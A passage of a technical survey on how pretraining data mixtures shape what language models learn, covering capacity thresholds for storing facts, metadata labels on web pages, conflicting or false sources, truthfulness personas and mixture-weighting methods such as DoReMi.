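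Forgetting is another possible explanation. Gu and colleagues note that in 2024 Chang and colleagues inserted new facts during training, tracked how the model's memory of them faded, and suggested that a model might never retain a fact that appeared too rarely. A model that forgets a biography before seeing it again would show a threshold even if it had spare capacity. The results at a constant number of passes fit both explanations, but the capacity explanation also predicts how the threshold depends on model size.

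Thresholds also appeared for simple skills. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models again went from failure to success as the collection's weight or the model's size increased. In one run, a model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 5% of the 99 million possible problems, so it had learned a procedure that worked on new cases. Models showed the same pattern when the task was to find the largest of 30 numbers.

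### Where the threshold comes from

Let r be the mixture weight of the biographies and p the probability that a given fact comes up at a random point in them. If loss is measured in bits, storing one bit about a fact lowers the loss by one bit each time the fact comes up, which lowers the average loss on the biographies by p. The biographies have weight r, so the total loss falls by rp.

The alternative is to spend that bit on web text, which has weight 1 − r. If F(M) is the lowest web loss that capacity M allows, one more bit lowers the total loss by (1 − r) times −F′(M), the slope of the web curve with its sign reversed. Comparing the two, the best model stores none of the facts when

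p × r/(1 − r) < −F′(M)

Suppose storing every fact takes H bits, leaving M − H for web text. The best model stores all the facts when

p × r/(1 − r) > −F′(M − H)

Between these two conditions, the model stores some of the facts. When H is small compared with M, the slope hardly changes between M − H and M, so a slight increase in r takes the model from storing none of the facts to storing all of them. The theory therefore predicts an abrupt change for models with spare capacity, like those in the experiments.

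To find out how the threshold depends on size, Gu and colleagues assumed that web loss follows a power law, as in the scaling laws of the previous section:

F(M) = C + A/M^α, so −F′(M) = αA/M^(α+1)

At the threshold, the two marginal values are equal, which gives

r/(1 − r) = αA/(p M^(α+1))

When r is small, r/(1 − r) is close to r, so the critical weight is proportional to 1/(p M^(α+1)). The fit to FineWeb-Edu gave α = 0.283, so a model ten times as large should have a critical weight about 19 times lower (10^1.283 ≈ 19). The proportional drop is smaller when the critical weight is large. For example, a critical weight of 40% would drop to 3.4%, about a twelfth of its original value.

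The researchers measured this exponent with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some of which appeared far more often than others. The biographies had a combined weight of 1%. For each model size, the researchers found the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. On a log-log plot, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.152, compared with the predicted 1.283. At the measured slope, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times as rare. The fairly close agreement supports the capacity account because the prediction used only the loss on web text.

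The researchers found a similar relationship in existing models, using questions about Wikidata facts and measuring each subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. Larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families answered questions about less popular subjects, although the slope varied between families. The relationship is loose, and when they used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

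In ordinary text, a fact's overall frequency matters more than the weight of any one source. Wikipedia has a tiny weight in Olmo 3's training mix, but many of its facts also appear in news reports, books and other web pages, and each appearance adds to the fact's marginal value. A fact found on only one page doesn't gain this extra value. The derivation assumes that the two sources share no information, which is true of invented biographies but not of an encyclopaedia.

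### Raising the value of each fact

The critical weight is proportional to 1/p, so a developer can lower it by making each fact appear more often within its source. One way is to discard some facts. If S facts appear equally often, p is proportional to 1/S, so keeping half of them doubles p and halves the critical weight.

Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, 1.28 million biographies and a weight of 20%.

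| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The accuracies appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers dropped. With a quarter of the biographies kept, a model that memorised all of them would score only about 25%, so 23.5% is close to the maximum. The best choice was to keep as many biographies as possible without falling below the threshold, and keeping another 80,000 ruined the result.

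Raising the weight was a worse option. At 30%, with all the biographies included, accuracy on them was still near zero, and the average score on five general tests was 2.1 points lower than for a model trained on web text alone. Subsampling at 20% lowered that average by about 1 point. It also raised the loss on web text by about 0.02, but the loss rose by the same amount in the run with 800,000 biographies, where the model learned almost none of them, so storing facts can't fully explain the increase.

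These runs allow a rough check of the formula. The product p × r/(1 − r) is about 4% higher for 720,000 biographies at a weight of 20%, which the model partly learned, than for the full set at 30%, which it didn't learn. The formula puts these two in the right order, but this may be luck, since the values are so close and each setting was run only once.

The formula is less accurate across model sizes. The lowest product at which learning began was only three to four times lower for the 410-million-parameter model than for the 70-million-parameter one, whereas the predicted and measured exponents imply a fall of eight to ten times. Training length may explain the difference, because the theory describes fully trained models and a real run can stop long before that. Near the threshold, the smaller model went through its biographies about 300 times and the larger one only about 90 times.

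Rewriting facts in fewer words also raises p, without discarding anything. Gu and colleagues tested this on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each. They condensed each person's name, birth date and occupation into one short line and added these lines to the original text, keeping the overall weight at 10%. A short line uses far fewer tokens than a paragraph, so each fact appears more often in the same number of training tokens.

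When the short lines amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often, and a 410-million-parameter model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, the facts appeared three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many. A threshold would produce gains this large from modest increases in frequency. Scores on general tests were about the same as in the run without the short lines. Random subsampling also worked on this dataset, and keeping half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned.

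Each remedy has a drawback. Subsampling removes some facts from the training data, so it makes sense only if knowing some facts well is better than knowing none. The short lines raise the frequency only of the facts they contain, which here were birth dates and occupations, so they don't help the model learn the rest of a person's life story.

### When a larger model ends the competition

Mohri and colleagues proved a low-rank result that gives a simpler picture of how competition can end. They considered a linear model that maps an input vector to an output vector and must perform k tasks. Task i occurs with probability pᵢ and needs a single component, which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. The inputs of different tasks lie in separate directions, so the input always identifies the task.

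The model's rank R is the number of components it has. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ are the positive singular values of the combined problem, which measure how much each component contributes, the lowest possible error is

σ²_(R+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

The noise is the part of the output that no model can predict, and the other terms are the contributions that the model lacks the capacity to represent. Once R reaches ρ, which is at most k, those terms are zero and the model achieves the best possible result on every task.

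If three tasks are equally difficult, have unrelated outputs, and make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, each task's squared singular value is proportional to its frequency. A model of rank 2 performs the two common tasks perfectly and fails completely on the rare one, which has the lowest marginal value, as in the biography theory. Adding one component, for a rank of 3, lets the model perform all three perfectly, even though the rare task still makes up only 10% of the data.

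In this linear model, competition ends at a definite size because the list of tasks is finite. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, there is always more to learn from web text. Facts must be common enough to be worth storing, and although this threshold falls as models grow, some facts are too rare at any finite size. Real web text is probably closer to this theory because it contains so many rare facts. Both theories imply that competition between sources harms small models more than large ones, which fits the experiments in which junk text harmed small models most.

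The result also depends on having unlimited data and inputs that the model can tell apart by source. A model can easily tell program code from recipes, but two pages that answer the same question differently may begin with the same words.

If two tasks write to the same output direction, a single component can serve both by reading from the sum of their input directions. The model then needs fewer components than there are tasks. Learning something once for several sources saves capacity, and most real sources have a lot in common.

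### Why real mixtures often change smoothly

Nearly all text uses the same grammar and common vocabulary, but chemistry papers and football reports differ in their rarer facts. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, built a theory on this idea by assuming that sources share their most common skills and have separate rare ones, so that only the rare skills compete for capacity.

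Their theory also explains how all-or-nothing learning can produce a smooth curve. Suppose the kth most common skill in a source appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^a, where a is greater than 1. A model that learns only the x most common skills has a remaining loss proportional to 1/x^(a−1). Because the skills differ in frequency, they have different thresholds. As the model grows or the source's weight rises, the model crosses these thresholds one by one, and its loss on the whole source falls gradually. Learning of the invented biographies changed abruptly because all the facts had the same frequency and therefore the same threshold.

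For two sources whose losses follow power laws with the same exponent α, setting the marginal values equal gives

m₁/m₂ = (w₁A₁ / w₂A₂)^(1/(α+1))

where A₁ and A₂ are the constants in the two power laws. With α = 0.283, doubling w₁ relative to w₂ raises the first source's capacity relative to the second by a factor of about 1.7. Neither source ever gets nothing, because the marginal value of the first few bits is extremely high. A developer who looks only at the average loss on a varied source would see steady progress, even while the model learned none of its rarest facts.

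Dai and Zheng also accounted for how often each skill appears in training. A model can still make errors on skills within its capacity if they appear too rarely, and this shifts the best weights towards sources that are harder to learn. Their formula assumes that sources share no rare skills, but in tests on artificial data its predictions stayed accurate when up to 40% of the rare skills were shared. These tests do not show how much overlap real sources have.

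Evidence on real text is harder to interpret. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. After 2,000 training steps, going from the small model to the large one improved the loss on mathematics about 2.4 times as much as going from the small model to the medium one, and the loss on knowledge about 4.3 times as much. Li and colleagues concluded that the capacity used for each source doesn't simply grow in proportion to model size.

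The results don't settle this, because two sources with different exponents would give different ratios even if their shares of capacity stayed the same. If the exponents were equal, the shares would be the same at every model size under the formula above. The experiment still shows that the extra parameters benefited the two sources differently, so a mixture that suits a small model may suit a large one less well.

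### When one source helps another

A model can also learn things from a second source that improve its predictions on the first. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, asked when such transfer makes the loss fall at a faster rate as data grows. Extra text often helps somewhat simply because there is more of it, but a faster rate means the advantage keeps growing.

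They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from many features. A target dataset and an auxiliary dataset follow the same rule but contain the features in different amounts. With the features numbered from common to rare, feature j has variance 1/j^α₁ in the target data and 1/j^α₂ in the auxiliary data, and δ = α₁ − α₂. If δ is positive, the rare features vary more in the auxiliary data, so it provides more information about them. The target dataset has n examples and the auxiliary one has n^γ.

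For predictions on the target, the two datasets together provide an amount of information about feature j proportional to

n + n^γ j^δ

The error from estimating that feature is proportional to the inverse. When γ is below 1 and δ is positive, the target data provides most of the information about common features, and the auxiliary data provides most of it about rare ones. The mixture improves on the rate of both datasets only if δ is greater than 1 and

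1 − δ/(1 + 2s) < γ < 1

Here, s measures how quickly features lose importance as they become rarer. If γ is below this range, the auxiliary data is too small to help with anything the target data doesn't already cover. If γ is 1 or more, the auxiliary data provides at least as much information about every feature as the target data does, so the target data no longer improves the rate. If δ is positive but no greater than 1, the rarest features the model learns account for most of the estimation error, and the mixture does no better than the auxiliary data alone once that data is plentiful.

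In one of the cases Wu and colleagues simulated, δ = 2 and s = 1.7, so γ must lie between about 0.55 and 1. At γ = 0.75, the error falls as n^(−0.77) with target data alone, n^(−0.75) with auxiliary data alone and n^(−0.875) with both. With a million target examples, the auxiliary dataset would have only about 32,000. If the constants in front of these rates were equal, adding it would cut the error to roughly a quarter of the error with target data alone. A small second source can therefore reduce error substantially when it covers what the first one lacks.

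Under the theory, auxiliary data can even be better than target data. With equal numbers of examples and a positive δ, the error falls faster with auxiliary data alone, because common features need few examples and more of the auxiliary examples cover rare features.

Wu and colleagues then trained language models with 81.5 million parameters, using posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as the target data and a mixture of six other sources as auxiliary data. The target data ranged from 4 to 20 million tokens, and they increased the auxiliary data at three rates, γ = 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. At 1.25, loss fell faster with both datasets than with either alone, but at 0.75 and 1.75 they saw no noticeable improvement in how fast it fell.

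As the theory predicts, the second source helped only at an intermediate rate of growth. But the theory requires γ to be below 1, and the rate that worked was outside that range. The auxiliary text did contain more of the tokens that were rare on StackExchange, and the advantage disappeared when the two datasets had very similar token frequencies. The experiment therefore supports the idea that complementary coverage helps, but not the exact conditions in the theory.

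Capacity doesn't matter in this regression theory, because the model can use any number of features and only data is limited. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, data is unlimited, capacity is limited, and training on one source doesn't help with another. In pretraining, data and capacity are usually both limited. A second source can improve predictions of rare words in the first while taking up capacity needed for the first source's rare facts.

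Measurements suggest that interactions between sources matter. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) added terms to a scaling law for how sources help or hinder one another. On models left out of the fit, the new versions predicted test results better than a Chinchilla law that ignored the sources, and the version with terms for pairs of sources did best on most tests. Such a fit can show that two sources work well together without explaining why, and the survey by Chen and colleagues found no widely accepted theory of what makes a mixture good.

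## How a model tells its sources apart and what it learns when they disagree

In the previous section's linear model, every input shows which task it belongs to. Real documents show their source less clearly. A page that opens with "The patient" could come from a medical journal, a novel or an advertisement for a clinic, and each would continue differently. What a model learns from a mixture therefore depends partly on whether it can tell the source from the text so far.

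### The ideal predictor

Write x for the text so far and y for the next token. In the mixture P = w₁P₁ + … + wₘPₘ, the probability of x followed by y is the sum over all sources of wᵢPᵢ(x)Pᵢ(y | x). Dividing by the probability of x gives

P(y | x) = q₁(x)P₁(y | x) + … + qₘ(x)Pₘ(y | x)

where

qᵢ(x) = wᵢPᵢ(x) / (w₁P₁(x) + … + wₘPₘ(x))

is the probability that the text comes from source i. The average loss is lowest when predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a perfectly trained model would make exactly this prediction. It amounts to two steps: find the probability of each source given the text so far, then average the sources' predictions with those probabilities as weights. At the start of a document there is no text to go on, and qᵢ equals the mixture weight. (Strictly, the weights here should count documents, which gives the same result as counting tokens if all sources have documents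 of equal length.)

Suppose chemistry papers have a weight of 0.05, and a certain technical term is 20 times likelier in them than elsewhere. Once the term appears, the probability that the text is a chemistry paper is

0.05 × 20 / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

so a source with 5% of the training text supplies about 51% of the prediction. If some next word has a probability of 0.30 in chemistry papers and 0.01 elsewhere, the ideal prediction for it rises from about 0.02 to 0.16. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability of a chemistry paper to about 95%. A tiny source can catch up in the same way. With the 0.04% weight of Wikipedia in Olmo 3, three such cues would be enough to make that source the likeliest one.

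The formula also limits how much loss uncertainty about the source can add. P(x) is never smaller than wᵢPᵢ(x), so the total loss on a document from source i exceeds that of an ideal model of that source alone by at most log(1/wᵢ). For a weight of 0.05, the limit is 3.0 in total, or 0.003 per token if the document has 1,000 tokens. For an ideal predictor, training on a mixture would therefore add almost no loss per token on long documents, and most of the added loss would fall on the first few tokens.

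The scrambled-text experiment by Mohri and colleagues shows this pattern. They took a model with 330 million parameters, trained with two scrambled tokens for every token of normal web text, and measured its loss on shorter and shorter openings of normal documents. Averaged over whole documents, it predicted better than a model trained without the scrambled text. It lost that advantage on the first token, where even an ideal predictor would have to allow for a scrambled document. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to do better here. This is consistent with the formula, because more capacity can't supply a missing cue.

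Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. With limited data and capacity, they have to learn both the cues that tell sources apart and what to predict for each source, and they can get either wrong.

### When junk looks like useful text

Unlike the random strings in the filtering experiments, the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* is hard to recognise, because it has the same kinds of facts in the same kinds of sentences as the useful data. One eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of invented people, which the model was supposed to learn. The other seven eighths were junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that the model learned almost nothing about any of them.

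| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored (no junk, 100 appearances = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| No junk | 1,000 | about 200% |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | as little as 5% |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 33% |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 67% |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| 7/8 junk about only 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |
| 7/8 junk, with a label on useful text | 100 | 50% |
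| 7/8 junk, with a label on useful text | 300 | 100% |

In the runs with 100 appearances, the useful facts appeared equally often with and without junk, and the runs with junk were eight times as long. Fewer appearances therefore can't explain the drop to a twentieth. The junk facts didn't take up the space either, since the model stored hardly any of them.

The label was a special token at the start of every useful biography. It contained no information about the people described, and nothing in training marked it as a sign of good text, yet it recovered most of the loss. One explanation is that, without a label, only the name distinguishes a useful biography from a junk one, so the model has to learn the name before it can identify the facts as worth storing. The result for repetitive junk fits this explanation, because the model soon learns the 1,000 names in the junk and can then treat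 any other name as part of the useful group.

Allen-Zhu and Li compared the token to a domain name at the start of each web page and suggested that models could learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. Their experiment used only two sources, both artificial, and knowing one fact never helped predict another. Real web pages come from millions of sites and already contain many other clues to their origin.

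### Labels on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested domain names as source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the source's domain name in front of each document and left the name's tokens out of the loss. For the last 10%, they trained on documents without labels so that the model would also work without them.

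A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so labels cut the data needed by a third. Scores rose by 5.2 points on one science quiz but fell on three other tests. The team ran each experiment only once, so a one-point gain would be weak evidence by itself, but labels also helped models ranging from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and models trained on three different web collections.

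The content of the label hardly mattered. Replacing each site's name with a random string fixed for that site gave the same average, 56.7%. Short topics written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, though producing them took about as much computing as training the model itself. Labels seem to work by showing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest this may help because the model learns to favour useful groups, as in the junk experiment, or because it organises what it learns better.

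A later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), confirmed the benefit of web addresses. Models trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched models trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for educational quality, topic or format brought no noticeable speed-up. The topic result disagrees with the earlier one. The specificity of the labels may explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues also found less benefit when they kept only the end of an address, such as "org". The failure of quality scores is easier to explain, since two documents with the same score may have nothing else in common, so the score is little help in predicting the next words.

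A label in the prompt can also steer a model after training, much as the formula implies. Gao and colleagues tested their model on common-sense questions without any worked examples. It answered 54.7% correctly with no label, 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. A later section covers labels for harmful text.

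### What a model fails to learn when it has labels

Gao and colleagues needed the last, unlabelled stage because a model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them, 5.4 points below ordinary training. The formula suggests this happens because a label supplies the source, so a model can lower its loss without learning to infer the source from the text.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off with artificial languages. A grammar built each sentence in five levels, using one of two sets of rules at each level, for 32 possible combinations. The label revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. Half the training sentences had labels, and the other half had blanks in their place. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabeled sentence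 and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

| Choices revealed by training labels | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed labels did very badly on the shortest of these prompts, although half their training sentences were unlabelled. On longer prompts, which contain enough evidence to identify the rules, the models trained with partial labels did better than the model trained without labels. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to read the choice of rules from the models' internal representations. After five tokens, they could do this for the model trained without labels, but their accuracy was near chance for models trained with three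 or five labelled choices.

The average loss on unlabelled text was almost identical for all four models, which agrees with the results on web pages. Higuchi and colleagues' explanation is that better predictions once the source is known make up for poorer inference of the source. That can't fully explain it, because the losses were also nearly equal at the fifth token, where completions differed most. The grammars are also far simpler than web text. Still, people often give language models very short prompts, and most of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used included worked examples, which made the prompts longer.

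### When sources contradict each other

The ideal predictor does not give an answer extra probability for being true. If 70% of the pages that answer a question are right, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the wrong ones, the right answer gets a probability of 0.7. If only 30% are right, it gets 0.3, and whether it is still the most likely answer depends on how much the wrong pages agree. If they are split equally among 20 different errors, each error gets 0.035, so the right answer is still the most likely. If they all make the same error, that error gets 0.7 and becomes the most likely answer.

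A model that always gives its most likely answer could thus be right more often than its training text, because mistakes vary. It is harder to establish whether real models favour correct answers more than this effect would explain. Krestnikov (2026), in the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested small models on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one in the same format. The errors were random in one version of the text and followed one false rule for each type of problem in the other.

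Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular incorrect solution. This test exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose a model assigns half its probability to the correct solution and half to errors, exactly as in the training text, but hasn't memorised which of 12 possible errors it saw for this problem. Each error gets about 0.04, so the correct solution, at 0.5, wins every comparison even though the model doesn't favour correct solutions over errors overall.

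Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors his generator could produce for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in the training text scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | One false rule: share of the correct solution, equal lengths |
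|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat the random error in 87.4% of pairs but received only 59.0% of the probability. The preference is real, since all four runs were clearly above 50%, but the probability share is only nine points above 50%, while the share of pairs is 37 points above. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received about half the probability at every model size. The last column compares only solutions of equal length, because shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities and the false rule produced slightly shorter solutions.

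The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. Small models spread some probability over solutions that never occurred, and summing over many possible errors counts that probability toward the errors. Even after training on similar problems with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. A weak preference in the small models could therefore go unnoticed.

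In another experiment, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, choosing between them at random for each problem. The proportion of pairs won by the correct solution rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. He had previously taken this rise as evidence that models prefer whatever is easier to compress, but has withdrawn that claim. Despite the paper's title, his experiments don't confirm the compression explanation, though it remains possible.

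When the false solutions followed one consistent rule, frequency mattered far more than truth. The model preferred false solutions in 72% of pairs when they made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Comparing pairs is fair here because one rule produces only one error per problem. With random errors, the correct solution kept an advantage even when outnumbered. With four incorrect solutions for every correct one, the correct solution's share was 36%, compared with 20% if the model had matched the frequencies.

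Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed much the same contrast. The correct solution had a share of 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent rule. Its share was only 43 to 45% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the models could learn to predict it. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may just have become less sure of the correct solution, which still beat the specific error they had been taught.

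The consistency of an error doesn't alone decide the outcome. One consistent false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, and the correct solution still had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. All the firm results come from formal mathematics, where a program can list every possible error. Krestnikov also swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs, and models again showed no preference against a consistent swap, but there were too many possible random swaps for a reliable comparison.

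### False facts after pretraining

Mohri and colleagues suspected that enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model the wrong capital, but they didn't test this. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had already learned the relevant facts in pretraining. They continued training the models on true and false statements about 52 subjects. Both kinds of statement came in the same styles, ranging from social media posts to academic prose, so style gave no clue to which were true.

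When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27 to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. At every level, between a quarter and a third of responses matched neither answer, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. If a model gave neither answer 30% of the time and otherwise reproduced the proportions in the new text, it would give the false answer 7%, 35% and 63% of the time when 10%, 50% and 90% of the statements were false. The observed rates are close to these, though slightly lower at the higher levels, perhaps because the models retained some of what they had learned before.

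Preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped suddenly. When all the statements were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Some of the original knowledge remained. When Churina and colleagues copied internal activations from the original model into the retrained one, they restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

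The new training text in this experiment contained only these statements, so its proportions differ from ordinary mixture weights. At a level of 10%, the model saw a high concentration of false statements about a few subjects. In ordinary pretraining, the same statements would be a tiny fraction of the text, and capacity limits might keep the model from learning either version. The experiment is therefore better evidence about updating a model on a small, contaminated collection than about pretraining.

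### Whether a model can infer who is reliable

In the experiments by Krestnikov and Churina and colleagues, right and wrong statements looked alike. On the web, they often differ in style, and the same outlet may be reliable on many subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models use these patterns. They call each author or outlet an agent, and a group of agents with similar writing and beliefs a persona. If truthful agents share features, a model can learn one truthful persona that covers many subjects. It can then infer the persona from a prompt and answer accordingly. In terms of the formula, the model infers a type of source, and can do this even for an outlet it has never encountered.

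The older evidence came from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether blood type influences personality. Joshi and colleagues recount that larger models at first gave less truthful answers, but that a 2022 follow-up found the trend reversed at still larger sizes. We would expect the first result if models that predict text better also predict popular errors better.

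Joshi and colleagues used the same questions to look for personas in Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They could predict whether an answer would be truthful from the model's internal state after it read the question but before it began to answer. The predictions were only moderately reliable, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. They then fine-tuned the model on truthful answers to most of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. Human evaluators judged 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the figure to 6.7%, while training on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it.

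This looks like a general shift towards truthful answers, since the training questions couldn't teach the facts needed in the test, though the model could also have exploited patterns in TruthfulQA. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, for example, so "no" is often correct. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error for 83 questions. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 30.7%, so the evidence for transfer is stronger for falsehood than for truth.

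A second experiment tested whether the training data must contain such groups. Joshi and colleagues invented arithmetic symbols that each had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. They trained a small model on equations from several agents, each starting with the agent's name. Some agents appeared with only three of the four symbols, and the researchers tested how the model completed those agents' equations with the fourth. When the other agents fell into a mostly truthful group and a mostly untruthful one, the model extended a truthful agent's behaviour to the new symbol. When the other agents were each truthful about different symbols, the model failed to do this and gave false answers even for the most truthful agent.

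They also found that the model had computed both answers. Just before the model wrote a result, a simple classifier could read the true answer from its internal state with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96%, whichever agent's name came first. Accuracy for unrelated answers was below 50%. This resembles the ideal predictor, which makes a prediction for each type of source and then chooses between them based on the context. Learning falsehoods therefore need not erase the truth, and a model may behave badly only in contexts that resemble its bad training data, which the section on dilution covers. However, naming the agent made the task much easier than it is with real text, where the model has to infer the source.

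If a model identifies its truthful persona by formal style, it will trust a false claim written in that style, much as the quality classifiers did. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models separate what is true from what merely sounds true. They took saved versions of Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining and gave each a list of obvious claims marked true or false, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris (true) or the Renaissance having begun in Japan (false). The models then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

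The obvious claims in the prompt fit two rules equally well, since the true ones also sound true, so the answers show which rule the model is inclined to use. That inclination didn't settle as training went on. Accuracy rose and fell sharply between saved versions, while scores on ten common tests stayed stable. On another task, where the model could either do simple sums or continue a pattern in the previous answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

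Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. One further training step barely changed the answers, and averaging the parameters of five saved versions reduced the swings without removing them. They suggest that deeper and shallower ways of solving a task compete for capacity, and that which one prevails depends on the documents in each stretch of training. Changes in the mixture can't explain the swings, because Olmo 3 trained on the same randomly shuffled data throughout this stage.

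## How mixture weights are chosen

With six sources, as in Olmo 3, and weights in steps of 10%, there are 3,003 possible mixtures, far too many to train a full-size model on each. So developers use much smaller training runs to estimate how well a mixture will work, or adjust the weights while the model trains.

Either way they need a target, a number they want to raise or lower. It can be a score on a set of tests, or a weighted sum of per-source losses,

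s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … + sₘLₘ

in which the developer fixes the weights sᵢ in advance. The training loss itself can't be the target, because its weights change along with the mixture. If code is easier to predict than web text, the mixture with the lowest training loss may be nothing but code.

### Changing the weights during training

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for weights that help the source on which a model is furthest behind. The developer trains a small reference model on some initial mixture, then trains a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the weights. The excess loss Eᵢ on source i is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, or zero if the proxy is already better. At each step, the proxy's parameters move to lower the sum

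w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₘEₘ

while the weights move to raise it. This makes the procedure a minimax problem, with one side minimising what the other maximises. The weights change by the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(ηEᵢ), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

where η sets the speed. Suppose two sources have equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1. With η = 1, one step moves the weights to 55% and 45%. DoReMi also mixes in a small equal share for every source, so that no weight reaches zero. The average of the weights over the whole run becomes the mixture for the large model.

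Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. Using raw loss would give more weight to random strings, on which neither model can improve. But the method doesn't account for what the developer wants the model to do. The same gap from the reference loss raises the weight of chat logs as much as that of scientific papers.

A more recent method leaves the mixture unchanged and adjusts how heavily each source's loss is weighted. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Data Schedule* that a mixture weight sets both how many tokens the model sees from a source and how strongly that source influences the parameters. Multiplying a source's loss by a coefficient changes only its influence on the parameters.

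The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, a 7-to-1 ratio. MMLU is a broad exam with four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Treatment of the same 30 billion tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45% | 36.62% |
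| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78% | 0.76% |
| Mixed throughout | 31.40% | 27.67% |
| Mixed, with mathematics errors counted double | 32.27% | 38.59% |
| Mixed, with coefficients set by LARE | 32.24% | 39.80% |

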